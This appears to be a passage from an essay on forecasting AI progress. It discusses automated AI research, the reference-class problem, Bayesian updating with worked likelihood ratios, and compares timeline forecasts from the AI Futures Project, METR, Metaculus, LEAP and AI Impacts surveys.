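### Research without a human step

AI would differ in kind from earlier machines only if no human step remained to set the pace. No machine tool or compiler came close to that. The last two rows of the table for the bottleneck formula show the difference this would make. AI can speed up research at most 20-fold when 95% of the work is automated, however good it gets, but when all of the work is automated, every improvement in the machines' speed speeds up the whole process.

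Current AI research isn't close to full automation either. Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself* lists the specialists whose work AI would have to take over, including people who develop the theory, write the code, scale up small models, find training data and check that the result is safe. By August 2026, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish, still under human supervision. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the company's longer research tasks in October. METR found a doubling on well-specified tasks, but Ball suspects that Anthropic's researchers usually specify those tasks, following goals that managers have set. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

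Anthropic has a formal threshold for accelerated research, which it reaches when AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company said in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed this threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models. The threshold concerns only speed, so a company can reach it while people still direct all the work.

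Fully automating AI research wouldn't guarantee runaway growth. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not, because ideas could become harder to find or the machines could run short of data and computing power for experiments. New data centres also need land, electricity and local consent. At least 20 American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents opposed them.

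Tamay Besiroglu, whose analysis of chess programs came up earlier, has a related objection to the idea of an "intelligence explosion". In Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he compares the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. His comparison is more persuasive for the economy than for AI research, which a single company can reorganise without waiting for farms or courts to change.

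METR found no significant limits on algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Much stronger evidence of self-sustaining feedback would come from a company whose models improved at an increasing rate while its staff, computing power and budget stayed the same. Nobody has published such a result, and competing companies have little reason to hold their inputs fixed long enough to produce one.

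## How far the precedent should move a forecast

Without such an experiment, forecasters have to rely on weaker evidence, including the history of automation. How much that history matters depends on the question. One question is whether AI will be able to carry out month-long, open-ended projects by, say, the end of 2030. A month is about 167 hours of a skilled person's work, and "open-ended" means that nobody has laid out the steps and no program can score the result. The other question is whether AI will change the economy quickly. This needs a separate forecast because firms could automate millions of short tasks without automating any month-long projects, or leave a very capable system mostly unused.

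### The reference-class problem

A common way to forecast an event is to find similar past cases, called a reference class, and count how often the event happened. However, every case belongs to many classes. Suppose 1 in 100 of a city's old wooden houses burns down each year, but only 1 in 1,000 of its houses with sprinklers. An insurer estimating the risk for an old wooden house with sprinklers could look only at houses of that kind. But if the city has six of them and none has burned down, that is too few houses to estimate the risk well.

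The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including versions of the theory that probabilities are degrees of belief. Many philosophers have seen it as a problem only for the theory that a probability is a frequency within a class. Hájek suggests treating all probabilities as conditional. The risk given that a house is wooden and the risk given that it has sprinklers are then both correct, without contradiction. But the insurer still has to set one premium, and Hájek accepts that choosing the right class for a decision remains a problem.

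According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, making many predictions at once helps with the problem but doesn't solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million houses can check which classifications predict fires well, but a forecaster can't do the same for AI because it will arrive only once.

AI belongs to at least three classes, and each suggests something different about long tasks:

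- *Industrial machines* ran for long periods by repeating short operations, and people handled the exceptions. A forecaster who uses this class would expect AI to do month-long projects only where somebody has rearranged the work to leave few unplanned choices.
- *Software* could do very long connected calculations once programmers had written the rules, and copying a finished program costs almost nothing. This class suggests that long tasks will come early where the rules or tests are clear, then spread quickly.
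- *General-purpose technologies*, such as steam power and electricity, took decades to change how firms worked. Their history says a lot about adoption but almost nothing about how long a task a machine can do.

A simple rule shows how much the choice can matter. If something hasn't happened in *n* years, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that it will happen within the next *m* years as

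$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year and that, before the first year, every possible value of it was equally likely. Counting 2026 as a complete year, and assuming that no machine has yet done a month-long, open-ended project, it gives these results for the end of 2030:

| Class | Starting point | Years so far | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
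| Industrial machines | Power loom, 1785 | 241 | 1.6% |
| Software | First stored program, 1948 | 78 | 4.8% |
| Agents built on language models | End of 2022 | 4 | 44% |

None of these is a good forecast, because the rule ignores how quickly the length of tasks AI can do has been growing. But the answers differ by a factor of almost 30, even though the rule and the deadline are the same. Language-model agents are the class most similar to the case in question, but like the six houses, they have a very short record.

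### A worked update

Forecasters can avoid choosing a single class by starting from a probability based on other evidence and asking how far the history should move it. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. To update, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}$$

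Here *H* is the hypothesis and *E* is the evidence. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will do month-long, open-ended projects by the deadline. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67. The evidence is the long record of machines that ran unattended. Those machines mostly didn't need judgement, so the forecaster puts the chance of such a record at 99% if AI will meet the deadline and 90% if it won't. Multiplying the odds by the ratio of those chances, 1.1, raises them to 0.73, which moves the forecast from 40% to about 42%.

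The same forecaster also gives a 40% chance that AI will change the economy quickly. This time the evidence is that steam, electric motors and computers all took decades to have their full effect. If firms can reorganise quickly whenever a technology is useful enough, at least one of the three would probably have spread faster. The forecaster therefore puts the chance of all three being slow at 45% if rapid change is coming and 90% if it isn't. The ratio of these two chances is 0.5, so the odds of rapid change fall from 0.67 to 0.33 and the forecast drops to 25%.

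So the history hardly changes the forecast about capability, but it takes more than a third off the forecast about the economy.

A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. One who already had electrification in mind when choosing 40% shouldn't also apply the ratio. Applying the 0.5 once for each technology would also be a mistake, and would reduce the economic forecast to 8%. The three technologies aren't independent pieces of evidence, because they spread slowly for partly the same reasons, such as the cost of reorganising firms that already worked.

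### How the three views would choose the ratios

The ratio for capability depends mainly on whether old machines succeeded by exercising judgement or by avoiding the need for it. The ratio for the economy depends on what slowed adoption. It should be close to 1 if the main obstacle was replacing buildings and engines, which adopting AI mostly doesn't require, and well below 1 if the main obstacle was changing how people work together, which adopting AI does require.

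The choice of cases also affects the ratio. Most American adults had a smartphone within ten years of the first iPhone, so including smartphones would make past adoption look faster. But buying a phone doesn't require anyone to redesign a firm, so smartphones are a weak precedent for changes that would transform the economy.

Supporters of the three views might choose ratios like these, again starting from 40% for both forecasts:

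| View | Ratio for capability | Capability forecast | Ratio for the economy | Economic forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI continues earlier automation | 0.9 | 38% | 0.25 | 14% |
| Earlier machines say little about AI | 1 | 40% | 0.5 | 25% |
| Learned systems are a new kind of automation | 1.3 | 46% | 0.8 | 35% |

People who think AI continues earlier automation might choose a value slightly below 1 for capability, because machines such as self-driving cars took decades to cope with open surroundings. They would put most of the weight on slow adoption, since they think most of the obstacles lie outside the technology.

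The view that earlier machines provide little evidence about AI's capabilities implies a capability ratio of 1. People who hold this view can still treat the slow adoption of those machines as evidence about how quickly AI will be adopted, because the firms that have to reorganise are similar to those that adopted the earlier machines.

Those who see learned systems as a new kind of automation might choose a number above 1 for capability, citing chess programs and Remote Agent as precedents for long chains of decisions. They might also expect agents to do some of the reorganising that adoption requires, and so give less weight to slow adoption in the past.

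These ratios are guesses, and someone could reasonably choose others. It is hard to justify a capability ratio far from 1, but the ratio for the economy depends on why adoption was slow, which people disagree about.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The earliest dates among prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, which bases them on trends in AI rather than on the history of automation. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, meaning he thought it was as likely to arrive before mid-2028 as after.

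In August the AI Futures Project compared three ways of estimating the date. One extrapolates METR's time horizon, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. Another extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The group's preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every *D* months, so the time until it reaches a target is

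$$t = D\log_2\frac{u_{\text{target}}-1}{u_{\text{now}}-1}$$

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. Reaching the target would then take 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which leads to spring 2028. He thought the current uplift could be as low as about 1.04. With that figure and the same doubling time, reaching the target would take 44 months, until spring 2030.

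All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters chose each method's inputs. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing.

METR's study of Anthropic then changed the group's forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that the study implies a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI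 able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group used several methods, all of which extrapolate from recent AI progress. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the group kept only the runs of its existing model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. But the model had not predicted the acceleration, and the group hasn't reached a firm conclusion about why. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so a long pause could make the dates wrong even if the forecasts are right about the technology.

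#### How much METR's study should count

An observation that was very unlikely under a model is a good reason to doubt the model. Suppose a forecaster gave a 10% chance to a rival model with much stronger feedback from AI to AI research. If the acceleration had a 40% chance under the rival model and a 4% chance under the old one, the likelihood ratio is 10, and observing the acceleration raises the rival's probability from 10% to 53%.

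This assumes that the acceleration was real. If METR had a 20% chance of reporting an acceleration even when there was none, the probability of such a report is 52% under the rival model and about 23% under the old one. The likelihood ratio falls to 2.2, and the rival model's probability rises only to 20%. A modest chance of error therefore removes most of the update, so Anthropic's redactions matter to anyone who wants to use the study.

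Other people have changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR's study, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described rapid internal progress. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away rather than a few months.

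### Surveys and forecasting panels

Panels of forecasters usually expect later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records). In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming AGI does arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%).

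The institute's definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Many systems that could do month-long projects would not meet it, so the capability in the worked example could arrive much earlier.

Panellists can use any evidence, so their forecasts presumably combine AI trends with historical base rates, but outsiders can't tell how much weight each gets. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contributed about equally to the variation in forecasts. The median therefore doesn't show how widely the experts' opinions range.

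The average expert in LEAP thought that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a scenario of rapid progress. This isn't a 23% chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be certain that 23 out of 100 panellists will choose that scenario and also certain that those 23 will be mistaken. The institute changed its report's wording after a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out the difference.

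The panels' recent record is another reason to expect earlier dates than the panels forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that superforecasters and experts underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, while company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. That record is short and mostly concerns what AI can do, so it is weaker evidence about economic change.

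The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the history of automation does. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the results of a December 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 AI researchers. They gave 2042 as the date at which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when asked when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098, although an occupation consists of tasks. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap. People may think of slow historical change when asked about occupations and of what AI can do when asked about tasks. About 10% of the researchers invited replied, and the sample probably underrepresents those at leading AI companies.

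In late July 2026, the forecast for the "first general AI system" on Metaculus, an online platform that combines many people's predictions, was October 2032. To qualify, a system must also have some physical skill, such as assembling a model car.

| Forecast | Event | Central date | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | AI trends |
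| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 | Combined judgement, with no fixed method |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2042 | Researchers' judgement |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Judgement, probably both trends and base rates |

These forecasts are about AI capability or something close to it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) collects separate forecasts of how AI will affect the American economy. Separating the two makes sense because a forecaster can accept an early date from this table and still expect economic change to take decades.

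### Trends and the month-long project

A forecast of capability depends far more on which trend is used than on the record of earlier machines. By a rough calculation from OpenAI's success rates, if the growth since March continued, its agents' 50% horizon would reach 167 hours in mid-2029, but their 80% horizon would not reach that length until about 2041.

Both dates come from extrapolating two measurements much too far to be reliable, and OpenAI's tasks may be less open-ended than the projects in the worked example. But the gap of about 12 years between the dates comes entirely from requiring success 80% of the time instead of half the time. No plausible reading of the history of looms and autopilots would move the date by as much. A forecaster should spend more effort on defining success and finding newer measurements than on studying earlier automation.

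The history deserves real weight in the economic forecast until there is good evidence that firms are reorganising around agents faster than they did around motors. A doubling of agents' abilities wouldn't be enough evidence, because firms can be slow to adopt a technology even when it is improving rapidly.

### Observations on which the views disagree

Naam argues that the slow growth of OpenAI's 80% horizon already counts against scenarios such as *AI 2027*. It does, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the three views, since agents could be a new kind of automation and still improve slowly. The observations below would help more. The view that earlier machines are a poor guide to AI yields fewer predictions than the others, because it is mainly a caution against relying on old patterns. It would gain support if those patterns failed to hold, whether AI advanced faster or slower than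 expected.

| Observation | If AI continues earlier automation | If earlier machines say little about AI | If learned systems are a new kind of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of work that firms leave to agents without checking each stage | Grows gradually over decades | Follows measured reliability, with no typical historical pace | Grows within a few years of agents becoming reliable |
| Human time needed to check an agent's work | Remains a substantial part of the job | Varies by task, with factory supervision a poor guide | Falls sharply, first where programs can verify results |
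| Job features that best predict automation | Repetition and a pace set by equipment, as before 2019 | Repetition matters less where AI does the work | Ease of verification matters most |
| Preparing an agent for an unfamiliar task | Each industry still needs its own products and long adjustment | Past set-up costs don't predict the effort | An instruction in ordinary language is often enough |
| Success on work that programs can't score | Improves slowly, industry by industry | Only tests on that work can show the pace | Improves soon after success on work they can score |
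| Reorganisation of existing firms | Takes decades, as with electric motors | May still be slow, because firms have changed less than machines | Speeds up as agents do part of the redesign |
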